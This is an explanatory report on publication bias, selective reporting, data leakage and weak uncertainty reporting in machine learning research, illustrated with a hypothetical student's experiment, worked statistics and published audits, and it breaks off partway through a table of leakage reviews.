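# Positive-results bias and weak error reporting in machine learning research, and what they mean for safety culture

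## Publishing a machine learning result, and what critics say goes wrong

Positive-results bias is the tendency for researchers to write up and publish successful experiments more often than unsuccessful ones. It consists of publication bias, which affects whether a study appears at all, and outcome reporting bias, which affects which results a published study includes. Medical researchers have studied publication bias for decades. Researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, took the subject up late. In *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) credit a 2015 paper with the first formal account of publication bias in research on computational methods.

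Critics often add that the field reports error poorly, by which they may mean poor uncertainty reporting or poor error disclosure. Uncertainty reporting means stating how much a result could vary by chance, for example with error bars. Error disclosure means telling others about a mistake, failure or incident after finding it.

### One experiment, from idea to table

Nora, a hypothetical doctoral student, wants to improve a program that sorts photographs into a hundred categories. She adds a new layer to a standard neural network, and she also crops and recolours the training pictures in a new way. To find out whether these changes help, she needs a benchmark, which is a public dataset with an agreed way of scoring, and a baseline, which is the existing method she compares hers against. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a review of 107 earlier critiques of evaluation,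 notes that most empirical papers in the field follow this format.

Nora has a positive result if her network beats the baseline, and a negative result if the experiment is sound but the method does not do what she hoped. In statistical terms, Karl and colleagues describe a negative result as a failure to reject the null hypothesis, which is usually that a new method predicts no better than existing ones.

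Nora trains the network on a training set, chooses between versions of it using a validation set, and gets the final score from a test set. Data leakage occurs when information from the test set is used in training or selecting a model. It inflates the score, and it can happen by accident. In CIFAR-100, a popular collection of small images, 10% of the test images have duplicates in the training set, and Liao and colleagues report that removing duplicates lowered performance by as much as 14% in relative terms.

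Training also involves chance. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, so different seeds give different scores. Nora trains with five seeds and gets 80.9, 81.2, 81.4, 81.6 and 82.3% of the test pictures right. The published baseline is 81.8%. Her average, about 81.5%, is below the baseline, but her best run is above it. If she reports only the 82.3%, the figure is accurate, but readers can't know about the other four runs. The effect is large enough to matter in real comparisons. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which the seed alone produced statistically significant differences in the scores of leading methods.

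Before those final runs, Nora tuned her hyperparameters, which means she tried different settings of her method, such as how far the network adjusts itself at each step, and kept those that scored best. Researchers jokingly call this "grad student descent", after the gradient descent algorithm that trains the networks, because students often search for good settings by trial and error. Tuning is legitimate if Nora picks her settings on the validation set, but not if she peeks at the test set, which *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) calls "developing to the test set". The guide also points out that even if every team uses the test set only once, the community uses it many times, so the top method may simply be the one that happens to fit those particular examples.

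The evidence on that last worry is mixed. Gencoglu and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers collected a fresh test set for CIFAR-10, a related collection, and saw accuracy fall by 4 to 15%. A follow-up on the larger ImageNet collection suggested that the new pictures were slightly harder, rather than that models had adapted to the old ones. Liao and colleagues report little or no such adaptation after a decade of reuse on several famous benchmarks and in more than 100 public competitions. Most of those were classification tasks like Nora's, so her own habits are probably a bigger concern than the community's.

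Nora then compares her network with a baseline. She has spent two months tuning the network, but she gives the baseline an afternoon or copies its score from an old paper. This may favour her method more than any other choice she makes. In recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products, Liao and colleagues describe work in which a carefully tuned version of an old, simple technique outperformed all the newer methods. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning*, observe that most comparisons appear in the paper that introduces the new method, whose authors usually know it far better than its rivals. One small experiment, *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022), re-evaluated four methods, each on one new study design, and three of them did worse. The paper acknowledges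 that this is too little evidence to establish a general rate, but the direction is what one would expect if authors fit the test to the method.

An ablation removes one part of a method to see what that part contributes. When Nora takes out her new layer, the score does not change, so all of the improvement came from recolouring the pictures. A paper about a new layer sounds more impressive than one about recolouring, and she can write that paper by leaving the ablation out.

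Last, she fills in the table. Her method won on four of the six datasets she tried. With a page limit to meet, she leaves out the other two, which is outcome reporting bias. She can also pick the metric. In machine translation, unstated settings can change the standard BLEU score by as much as 1.8 points, Liao and colleagues note, while the top two systems on one dataset were 0.14 points apart. Authors print the best number in each column in bold, and readers tend to look for it. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) complain that researchers in much of the literature call a method better because it has more bold numbers.

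### Hypothesising after the results are known

Nora notices that her four winning datasets all contain outdoor scenes. She writes an introduction explaining why her method should suit outdoor scenes, as if she had set out to test that. In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr named this practice HARKing, for hypothesising after the results are known. With six datasets, some feature will nearly always separate the wins from the losses by luck, and a significance test means little once the researcher has chosen the hypothesis to fit the data. Kerr wrote that HARKing "translates Type 1 errors into theory", where a Type 1 error is a false positive. In machine learning, according to *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021), researchers may HARK by trying several ideas on a benchmark and publishing only the most promising, and the practice may extend to the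 choice of metric or dataset.

HARKing, or presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it came first, need not be deliberate. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) points out that hindsight can persuade a researcher that she expected the result all along. Hypotheses formed after the fact are also not always bad. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) distinguishes HARKing, which is undisclosed, from openly telling readers that the hypothesis came late. Readers who are told can give the finding less weight.

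*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) goes further. It is written as a debate, in which one speaker defends occasional HARKing with an example. Ann and Bob both expect a certain technique to win. Ann finds that a rival technique does better and publishes that finding as though she had predicted it. Bob keeps trying new datasets until his favourite wins. The speaker argues that Ann misreports how she reached her result but still reports what her data showed, whereas Bob's result is produced by his search. The other speaker condemns both practices, and the two agree that researchers should be allowed to relabel a study as exploratory, meaning that it generates ideas rather than tests them.

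Herrmann and colleagues argue that most machine learning experiments are exploratory work presented as confirmation. Preregistration, which means publicly filing hypotheses and an analysis plan before a study begins, would show readers which studies are exploratory and which are confirmatory. Karl and colleagues report that it has not caught on in machine learning, partly, they believe, because the field moves so fast. Gencoglu and colleagues propose that reviewers accept or reject a study on its design, before anyone runs it, though they doubt there are enough good reviewers to do this everywhere.

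### How conferences choose

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at large annual conferences, which accept a minority of submissions. The International Conference on Learning Representations, ICLR (2026), accepted 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions, or 27.4%. The year before, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions to its main track, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). NeurIPS had received 9,467 submissions in 2020. The chairs say this growth has made reviewing noisier and raised the chance that less experienced people handle a paper.

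Under the 2026 NeurIPS handbook, Nora would submit up to nine pages of main text anonymously. Reviewers score the paper from 1 to 6. She may answer their comments but may not revise the paper while they deliberate. An area chair, who oversees a batch of submissions, then decides with a more senior colleague whether to accept the paper. Reviewers need not read supplementary material, so Nora's two losing datasets may not affect the decision if she puts them there.

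The official review criteria are soundness, clarity, significance and originality, and no rule requires a new method to beat existing ones. The handbook even reminds area chairs that new approaches cannot match the best existing scores at first. Karl and colleagues think the problem arises in practice, because significance is hard to judge and a higher score is an easy substitute for it. They say that a researcher whose method fails to beat the state of the art, the best published result, may quickly abandon the work because it is unlikely to be accepted. Publication bias then operates before peer review, and the next team with the same idea spends months repeating the work.

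NeurIPS created a separate category for negative results for its 2026 conference, with a deliberately high bar. Such a paper must run counter to a popular belief, change how the community approaches an important question, and offer more than an experiment that "did not turn out as expected or hoped". The high bar is reasonable because most failed ideas teach little on their own, but it also means that an honest version of Nora's paper, reporting an average below the baseline and a layer that does nothing, would probably not qualify.

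### Lipton and Steinhardt's four patterns

The present debate began with *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, which two machine learning researchers, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), wrote for a debate workshop at ICML, another large conference. They criticized four habits in how researchers write papers and run experiments. They did not claim to be the first to complain. Drew McDermott had criticized artificial intelligence researchers for similar lapses in 1976.

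The critics first object that authors present speculation as explanation. Their example is batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals passing between a network's layers and makes training easier. The 2015 paper that introduced it credited the improvement to reducing "internal covariate shift", roughly the drift of those signals during training, but did not say how to measure it. Later work suggested that this explanation might be wrong, but by then other papers were repeating it as well known.

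Nora's missing ablation is an example of failing to identify the source of a gain. Lipton and Steinhardt cite Melis and colleagues, who re-examined published improvements in language modelling. The original papers credited new network designs, but Melis and colleagues found that better hyperparameter tuning explained the gains. When all the models were tuned with equal care, the LSTM, a design hardly modified since 1997, performed best.

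"Mathiness" is their word for mathematics that impresses without clarifying. The paper that introduced Adam, a very widely used training algorithm, included a theorem that the algorithm converges on convex problems, which have a single valley to descend into. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the theorem was perhaps unnecessary, and its proof turned out to be wrong. Adam still works well in practice. Lipton recalls that early in his doctorate, an experienced colleague told him a paper needed more equations, and was simply describing what sways reviewers.

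The last habit is misusing language. A 2017 paper claimed "dermatologist-level" classification of skin cancer. Its program had achieved low error on test images drawn from the same source as its training images. The phrase hides the difference between that test and the work of a dermatologist, who has to deal with whatever cases patients bring to the clinic.

The essay does not show how common these habits are. It argues from examples without counting cases, and it disclaims any full or balanced view of the field. Its authors chose examples mainly from established researchers, and from their own papers, to spare junior colleagues who could not easily answer back, so the examples are not a representative sample. They also describe their claim that the habits are growing as speculation.

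Some readers of Lipton and Steinhardt's early drafts objected that a field may progress faster with quick, untidy papers than with careful ones. The 2012 paper that began the boom in image recognition combined several techniques without ablations, and some later proved unnecessary, but waiting for the extra experiments might not have been worth the delay. Lipton and Steinhardt accept this but answer that in many cases meeting their standards takes only a few more days of experiments and more careful writing. That is a good answer for a project of Nora's size. It is weaker for very large models, and Lipton and Steinhardt grant that ablations can be impractical when computing is scarce.

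### Chance, mistakes and three ways of checking

Suppose Nora does print all five scores with error bars. Six months later she discovers that some test pictures were in her training set. Her result is wrong even though she reported its uncertainty well, because error bars show variation between runs and the leak affected all five. Whether readers learn of the leak depends on a separate practice, error disclosure.

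Most sciences routinely quantify uncertainty, but machine learning papers seldom include statistical analysis, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020). In *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) report that the largest conferences generally have no way to attach a correction to a published paper and cannot compel authors to withdraw one. They call voluntary withdrawal "culturally abnormal", and acknowledge relying partly on anecdote and personal experience.

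If Nora stays silent, someone else has to catch the mistake, and whether they do depends on how they check her work. A reproduction is an independent attempt to reach a paper's result, with or without its authors' code. Another laboratory can download Nora's files, run them and get exactly 82.3%, because the files contain the same leak. Pineau and colleagues concede that having the code does not guarantee that it is correct. Rebuilding the method from its description can expose bugs and unstated tricks, but it may repeat an unfair comparison. To test Nora's conclusion that her method is better, a team would have to tune the baseline as thoroughly as her network and try both on new photographs. Raff and colleagues warn that a result can be strictly reproducible and still meaningless if the original set-up was faulty.

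The vocabulary for these checks is a muddle, and the same word can stand for different ones:

| What the second team does | Term in Pineau and colleagues | Term in Raff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the authors' code on the same data | Reproducible | Reproducibility |
| Writes new code, uses the same data | Robust | Replicability |
| Keeps the analysis, uses new data | Replicable | Adaptability, or replicability |
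| Writes new code and uses new data | Generalisable | Replicability |

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, draw their researchers largely from machine learning. According to models of safety culture, an organisation should report its errors and near misses, protect the people who report them honestly, and change its practice in response. Can a profession that mostly publishes positive results sustain that kind of reporting?

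## Calculation and simulation: how reporting the best result inflates it

Nora's five runs averaged about 81.5%, and her best run was 0.8 points higher. Reporting the best of several runs gives a boost like this even when the method is no better than the baseline. Its size depends on the number of runs and how much they vary, and is fairly easy to calculate.

### The best of ten runs

Suppose two equally good methods each score 70 on average. Scores vary with the random seed and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, so about two thirds of runs land between 69 and 71. A researcher runs the baseline once and the new method ten times, then reports the new method's best run.

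A single run has an 84% chance of scoring below 71. The best of ten scores below 71 only if all ten runs do, and raising the single-run chance to the tenth power gives about 18%. A single run has a 93% chance of scoring below 71.5, while the best of ten has about a 50% chance. The average score for the best of ten, known as the expected maximum, is 71.54. The baseline's single run averages 70, so the expected false gain is about 1.5 points.

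More generally, if F(x) is the chance that one run scores at most x, then F(x)ⁿ is the chance that the best of n runs scores at most x. The expected best score is the mean of the distribution given by F(x)ⁿ. *Show Your Work* (2019) applies the same reasoning to the scores researchers observe while tuning, without assuming a bell curve, and plots the expected best validation score against the amount of searching.

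| Runs of the new method | Expected false gain, in points | Chance that its best run beats the baseline's only run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 67% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 83% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 91% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 99% |

The figures in the last column don't assume that scores are normally distributed. If one method gets ten runs and an equally good baseline gets one, each of the eleven runs is equally likely to score highest, so the baseline wins only one time in eleven. The gain from reporting the best run grows slowly, and going from ten runs to a hundred adds only 1 point. The gain is also proportional to the spread between seeds, so if the standard deviation were only 0.2 points, the best of ten runs would gain about 0.3 points.

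Averaging ten runs of each method removes the bias. The average of ten runs has a standard deviation of 1/√10, or about 0.32 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of about 0.45. The expected gap is zero, and 95% of the time the observed gap is smaller than 0.9 points. Differences between seeds alone would produce a gap of 1.5 points or more in fewer than one in a thousand comparisons. Averaging requires twenty runs instead of eleven. Comparing the best of ten with the best of ten would also be fair, but the gap would vary nearly twice as much.

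*We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) recommends reporting the whole distribution of scores over seeds, with one exception. If the aim is to compare the best models that two designs can produce, researchers should tune the seed like any other hyperparameter. That makes sense only if a lucky seed gives a network that is really better, and evidence from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, counts against this. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023), networks averaged 94.42% accuracy and some seeds exceeded 95%, a difference large enough for a paper to report as an improvement. But when the researchers split the test images into two halves, the network that did best on one half was no better than average on the other.

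Seeds can matter more in other settings. *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference* (2017) describes a language-processing network that scored 82.5% with one seed and 74.3% with another. This was the largest gap among many pairs of runs, so it was itself selected for being extreme, but a difference of about 8 points is still large.

### Luck in the test questions

Rerunning a method with different seeds shows how much the score depends on the seed, but not how much it depends on which questions are in the test set, because every run uses the same ones. A different set of 500 equally suitable questions would have produced a different score.

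The standard error is the usual measure of how much a score depends on which questions were sampled. It is the typical distance between the score on these questions and the score on an endless supply of similar ones. For a score p on n independent questions, each marked right or wrong, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n). At 70% accuracy on 500 questions, it is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 66% to 74%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

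Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example in which model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52. Both models are deterministic, so rerunning them changes nothing, and someone who judged noise by rerunning would conclude that B is certainly better. But with 100 questions, the number of right answers has a standard deviation of about 5, so a lead of 2 is weak evidence that B is better. Wang criticises several evaluations of language models for measuring only the variation between runs.

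*Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions* (2018) examines an older and opposite mistake, which is to train each method once and apply a significance test to the two test scores. The significance test accounts for chance in the choice of test questions, but it compares only two particular trained networks, and another pair of seeds might have reversed their order. Nora needs several seeds to make a claim about her method, and enough test pictures to make a claim about photographs in general.

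Choosing the best of several attempts also inflates the score, because the best attempt is partly the one that was luckiest on the test set. If ten people guess at random on 100 yes-or-no questions, their scores average 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the best of them typically scores about 58%. On 10,000 questions, the best would score about 51%. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (2024) recommends that when developers have tried several times, their language model should be compared with the best of several random guessers. With fewer than several hundred examples, even a few tries make this baseline at least 10% higher than the ordinary random baseline.

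The standard-error formula is less reliable on small benchmarks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks with known true accuracies and found that, with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the truth only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. A model that gets 20 out of 20 has a standard error of zero, which implies that its true accuracy is certain to be 100%. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from about 84% to 100%. Benchmarks for advanced abilities are often small because good questions are expensive to write.

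A different problem arises when questions come in groups, such as several about the same passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong, so ten such questions provide less information than ten about different passages. When Miller (2024) corrected for this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the standard error on the reading test DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. He used models from Anthropic, the AI company where he works. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), work by Messing this year found that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

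### Why paired comparison helps

Most papers compare one system with another, and using the same questions for both is an easy way to reduce the noise. Suppose an old model answers 350 of 500 questions correctly (70%) and a new one answers 365 (73%). If each had been tested on a different set of 500 questions, the standard error of the 3-point gap would be about 2.9 points, so the gap would be weak evidence that the new model is better.

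But the two models answered the same questions. Suppose both were right on 335 and both wrong on 120. Those 455 questions don't favour either model. Of the other 45, the new model got 30 right and the old one got 15. The paired standard error depends on these disagreements and is about 1.3 points, so the 3-point gap is now more than two standard errors, enough to pass the usual 5% test. If the models had disagreed on 155 questions, with the new model right on 85 and the old one on 70, the gap would still be 3 points, but the paired standard error would be 2.5 points and the result would be inconclusive.

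The variance of the difference A − B is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B). The covariance is usually positive, because two models tend to score low on the same questions. Miller calls the resulting reduction in noise "free". It requires no new data, but it does require the score on every question, which papers often don't publish.

Miller illustrates the effect with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test with 5,000 questions, while Dreadnought leads by 3.1 on a programming test with 164 questions and by 2.7 on a multilingual test. Dreadnought leads on two of the three tests, but only Galleon's lead is statistically significant after the analysis pairs the models' scores by question and corrects for grouped questions in the multilingual test.

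He also gives a formula for how many questions a comparison needs. On plausible assumptions, detecting a true gap of 3 points 80% of the time, with a 5% false-positive rate, takes about 1,000 questions. By the same formula, a 500-question test can reliably detect only gaps of about 4 points or more.

Language models add more noise because they can answer the same question differently each time. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. In an example of Miller's where difficulty is evenly spread, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

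Wang measured how much these techniques help in practice, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. The programming test HumanEval, with its 164 problems, shows the typical pattern for models that score around 50%:

| Analysis | Gap needed for significance at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
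| Paired, averaged answers | 2 to 4 points |

Pairing and averaging work much better together. Pairing removes most of the luck in the questions, and most of what remains is usually luck in the answers, which averaging reduces. Wang's data come only from tests with right and wrong answers, and the analysis does not correct for grouped questions, so some of the gaps needed may be larger.

Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons, so at a 5% error rate per pair we would expect a few false differences. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a public ranking of nine language models on the general-knowledge test MMLU. After correcting for the number of comparisons, it found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends paired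 analysis to any number of models and concludes that analysts must account for both pairing and the number of comparisons before they trust a ranking.

### What share of published gains is real

These errors matter more when only successes are published. Suppose researchers try 1,000 ideas and 100 of them work. Experiments detect half of the real gains, so 50 good ideas look successful. By luck, 5% of the 900 useless ideas, or 45, also look successful. If researchers publish every apparent success and no failures, readers see 95 gains, of which 50 (53%) are real.

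Now suppose 30% of useless ideas appear to succeed. That gives 270 false gains beside the same 50 real ones, so the share of apparent gains that are real falls to 16%.

A false-positive rate of 30% can arise without fraud. Komiyama and Maehara (2018), in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, show that if each of N independent results has a 5% chance of being a false positive, the best of them will appear significant with probability 1 − 0.95^N, which is 30% for seven results. If a researcher skips the significance test and checks only whether the best of ten runs beats the baseline's single run, a useless idea will appear to succeed 91% of the time.

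The 16% figure may be too low, because seven tries also give good ideas more chances to succeed. If each try detects a real gain half the time, and tries are independent, then seven tries detect 99 of the 100 real gains. The real share is then about 27%, still only half of what honest testing gives. The starting assumption matters even more. If half of all ideas work, instead of a tenth, the original calculation gives 91% for honest testing and 63% for seven tries. Nobody knows the true proportion in machine learning, and it is hard to find out because most failed experiments go unpublished.

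Reporting the best result also exaggerates real gains. If a method truly improves the score by 0.5 points and its runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will, on average, show an improvement of about 2 points.

Komiyama and Maehara show that testing on more datasets can make the inflation worse if authors choose which ones to report. If two equally good methods are compared on 40 datasets, the new one will do better on about 20 by luck. If only those 20 are reported, the new method appears to win consistently, and the difference is highly significant on a standard test. In an experiment on 66 real datasets, Komiyama and Maehara could make logistic regression, a simple method, appear to beat a stronger one that won on most of them. They propose that an inspector test both methods on further datasets, chosen without regard to the outcome. If the published gains are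 much larger than the gains on the new datasets, the authors probably picked favorable ones.

### Roth's experiments on 2,047 datasets

The calculations so far assume a spread between runs. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the inflation directly by running a clean procedure and a leaky one on each of 2,047 datasets. The datasets are tables with a median of about 1,900 rows, and the task is always to sort the rows into two classes. Both procedures used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the rows into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. Roth scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

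Rescaling the data before splitting it, the mistake that textbooks warn about most, barely changed the AUC. Choosing the best of ten configurations by test score had a much larger effect, giving an AUC 0.040 higher than choosing one at random, and 92% of datasets showed some inflation.

Part of the 0.040 gain comes from choosing configurations that really are better. Roth estimates that about 90% of the gain is luck at the median dataset size, but this assumes that differences between seeds are pure noise. With only one configuration to choose from, the gain should have been zero, but it was −0.021. Roth attributes this to the noisier single evaluation, though noise alone should average out over so many datasets. The two procedures probably differ in some other way too, which makes the exact size of the gain uncertain.

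For seeds, the paper gives two figures that look contradictory. The larger, +0.045, is the best of ten seeds minus the average over seeds, for a model that Roth does not name. The smaller, +0.016, is also for ten seeds, but it comes from a separate experiment on 1,965 datasets and applies to random forests, which combine many randomly built decision trees. In that experiment, the random forests' gain rose to 0.026 with 100 seeds, while the gain for logistic regression, which involved no randomness, was exactly zero. But Roth's summary page, *Which leakage types actually matter?* (2026), gives 0.08 for 100 seeds, which again suggests that two different measures are in use.

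Roth does not reconcile the gains of 0.045 and 0.016. As a rough check, the expected-maximum calculation implies that gaining 0.045 from ten tries would require scores with a standard deviation of about 0.03, while gaining 0.016 would require about 0.01. A control experiment found a median standard deviation of only 0.003 for random forests. A few very unstable datasets could raise the average, but the larger gain probably reflects a less stable model, or seeds that also changed how the rows were divided. The safer figure for the effect of a training seed on a known method is 0.016.

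The inflation declines as datasets grow:

| Rows in the dataset | Gain from the best of ten seeds | Gain from choosing a configuration on test data |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.137 | +0.115 |
| 500 | +0.060 | +0.049 |
| 2,000 | +0.059 | +0.053 |
| 5,000 | +0.007 | +0.036 |
| 10,000 | +0.005 | +0.039 |

The figures for up to 2,000 rows come from 239 datasets, cut down to each size, while those for 5,000 rows and above come from a different set of 152. The seed column drops suddenly exactly where the datasets change. If the effect of luck shrinks with the square root of the number of rows, as Roth assumes, the gain should have fallen from 0.059 to about 0.037, not to 0.007. Seed inflation plausibly shrinks as datasets grow, but the change of datasets weakens the claim that it "vanishes" by 5,000 rows. The gain from choosing a configuration levels off because, on large datasets, one algorithm really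 does beat another.

Roth also checked the 95% intervals that researchers often compute from the spread of the five cross-validation scores. This calculation treats the scores as independent, but any two of the five models share most of their training rows, so the intervals come out too narrow. Only 55% of them contained the true AUC. A standard correction for having just five scores raised this to 70%, and the best of six methods reached about 87%.

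The "true" AUC in this test was an estimate from the half of the rows that Roth had set aside. That estimate is about as noisy as the cross-validation score from the other half, so even a perfect 95% interval would contain it only about 83% of the time. The usual intervals contain it much less often than that, but the best method may be close to correct.

The results also call for caution because Roth worked alone, develops software meant to prevent these errors, and has not yet released the raw results. In the study's favour, the main effects were almost the same in two halves of the collection that Roth had separated beforehand. None of the experiments used neural networks, text or images, so it is untested whether the figures apply to language models.

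## Audits: what published papers report and leave out

Roth's experiments measure how much a bad practice inflates a score, but not how common the practice is. To find that out, several teams have read many published papers and counted those that used a weak baseline, left out error bars or contained a mistake.

### Machine learning against standard fluid solvers

Engineers describe the flow of air and water with partial differential equations, which relate a quantity to its rates of change in space and time. Most of these equations can't be solved exactly, so computational scientists have spent decades writing programs that approximate the solutions. These standard solvers run faster on a coarser grid but give less accurate answers. Many researchers have tried to train neural networks that give good answers faster than standard solvers do.

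McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, tried to find every paper up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared the method's speed with a standard solver's. Of the 82 papers they found, 76 reported that machine learning beat the standard solver, 4 reported that it did worse, and 2 reported similar or mixed results.

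McGreivy and Hakim, of Princeton's plasma physics laboratory, then checked the 76 successes against two rules. The first is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Researchers often train a network on data from a slow, very accurate solver and then time the network against that same solver. The network is less accurate, so part of its speed comes from accepting more error. McGreivy and Hakim point out that the standard solver could also run orders of magnitude faster at lower accuracy. The second rule is to use an efficient solver for the equation, since a poor choice can be orders of magnitude slower than the best one.

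Sixty of the 76 papers (79%) broke at least one rule, 14 passed, and 2 were doubtful. The 14 that passed tended to claim smaller gains. McGreivy and Hakim generally passed a paper on a rule when they were unsure, so the count probably doesn't overstate the failures, although they graded the papers against rules they wrote themselves.

McGreivy and Hakim also repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline, and the stronger baseline won seven. One network, reported as 12 times faster than a standard solver, was 35 to 500 times slower than a better one. Another was still faster, but its speed-up shrank from a thousandfold to sevenfold. They mostly picked highly cited work on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, so seven in ten isn't an estimate for all 76 papers, but other researchers were building on the papers they picked.

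### How to infer results that nobody published

Suppose 100 teams try to beat a standard solver, 76 succeed, and 20 of the 24 failures go unpublished. Now suppose 1,000 teams try, 76 succeed, and 920 of the 924 failures go unpublished. Someone who counts papers finds 76 wins and 4 losses in both cases. Counting papers can show how often something appears in print and whether that is changing, but not how many attempts were made.

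McGreivy and Hakim therefore looked for indirect signs. In a random sample of abstracts in the area, they found 232 that mentioned positive or negative experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both kinds, and none mentioned only negative ones. The share of positive-only abstracts is unusually high compared with other sciences, but a technique that works would also produce mostly positive results.

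Their close reading of the 82 papers gives better evidence of outcome reporting bias. Some authors gave running times for only some of their equations. Some compared their method with a strong baseline in the main text and a weak one in the abstract. Some methods that succeeded on one equation did worse when later papers tried them on other equations or with other settings, which would make sense if the original authors had published only their best cases.

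The audit also included a natural experiment on whether papers leave out unfavorable speed comparisons. Physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) are a popular way of solving these equations, but specialists know that they are far slower than standard solvers on ordinary problems. If authors reported speed whatever the outcome, PINN papers would mention it about as often as the 76 successful papers. But 80% of the successful papers compared speed in the abstract, against 8% of 60 randomly chosen PINN papers. Only 12% of the PINN papers made the comparison anywhere.

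This contrast overstates the bias. The 76 papers were in the sample only because they compared speed, so the high rate among them partly reflects how they were chosen. PINN authors may also leave out the comparison because their readers already know the answer, or because they care about something other than speed. Even so, 12% is low for a fact that matters to anyone choosing a solver. McGreivy and Hakim say they have evidence of reporting bias, not proof. Their evidence is also much stronger for results missing from published papers than for whole studies that were never published. Measuring how many studies go unpublished would require asking researchers about abandoned projects or following projects from the start.

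### Whether fluid equations are a special case

One subfield isn't enough to estimate a rate for all of machine learning, and this one is unusual in some ways. McGreivy and Hakim attribute part of the problem to machine learning researchers' lack of expertise in numerical methods, and part to numerical analysts publishing few benchmarks that would show outsiders which solver to use. Most machine learning papers compare learned methods on a shared dataset, where the baseline's score is often already published, so weak baselines should be rarer in those papers.

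An audit of graph machine learning, which trains models on networks such as the links between atoms in a molecule, suggests that papers still often understate how well existing methods perform. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used a language model to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. Of the papers he analysed, 67.1% reported a score for at least one method that was significantly lower than one another paper had already recorded. The rate was lower for a group of datasets with a maintained public leaderboard, where authors can easily look up the best known score. The errors were often large. In 38.5% of cases, using the better score would have closed at least half the gap between the method and the best result on that dataset.

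The 67.1% probably overestimates the share of unfair papers. A paper counts if even one of its baseline scores is low, and results tables can list many baselines. Ritzert didn't correct for the number of comparisons, and when neither paper gave a standard deviation, he treated any difference as significant. He also compared each score with the highest on record, which partly reflects luck, as the best of ten runs does. Some of the scores may come from slightly different test procedures. The fluid audit used a more telling criterion, whether the paper's main claim rested on an unfair comparison. Still, Ritzert found the same fault in a subfield with shared datasets and different competing methods, so ignorance of numerical methods can't be the whole explanation.

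He also found papers in which the new methods did worse than a multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network that ignores the links in the graph. In 57.3% of the papers that reported results on a small dataset called Cornell, the best perceptron score in the literature was higher than the scores of all the more elaborate methods in the paper.

### Leakage in sciences that use machine learning

The best-known audit of data leakage concerns other sciences. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, distinguish research that creates or improves machine learning methods, such as a new image classifier, from research that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim, such as the claim that civil wars are predictable. They surveyed only the second kind. They gathered 22 reviews from 17 fields, in which reviewers had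 found leakage in a total of 294 papers. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers.

In one leak, a model predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient took drugs for it. In another, researchers put images from the same patient into both the training set and the test set, then claimed that their model would work on new patients.

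Kapoor and Narayanan call their total a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read only the papers and not the code. But 648 is a count and not a rate. Only 20 of the 41 reviews on the list also give the number of papers examined. Adding those up gives 560 faulty papers out of 1,014, or 55%, with enormous differences between reviews:

| Field and year of the review | Papers examined | Papers with leakage |
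|---|---|---|
| Law, 2023 | 171 | 156 (91%) |
| Radiology, 2022 | 50 | 39 (78%) |
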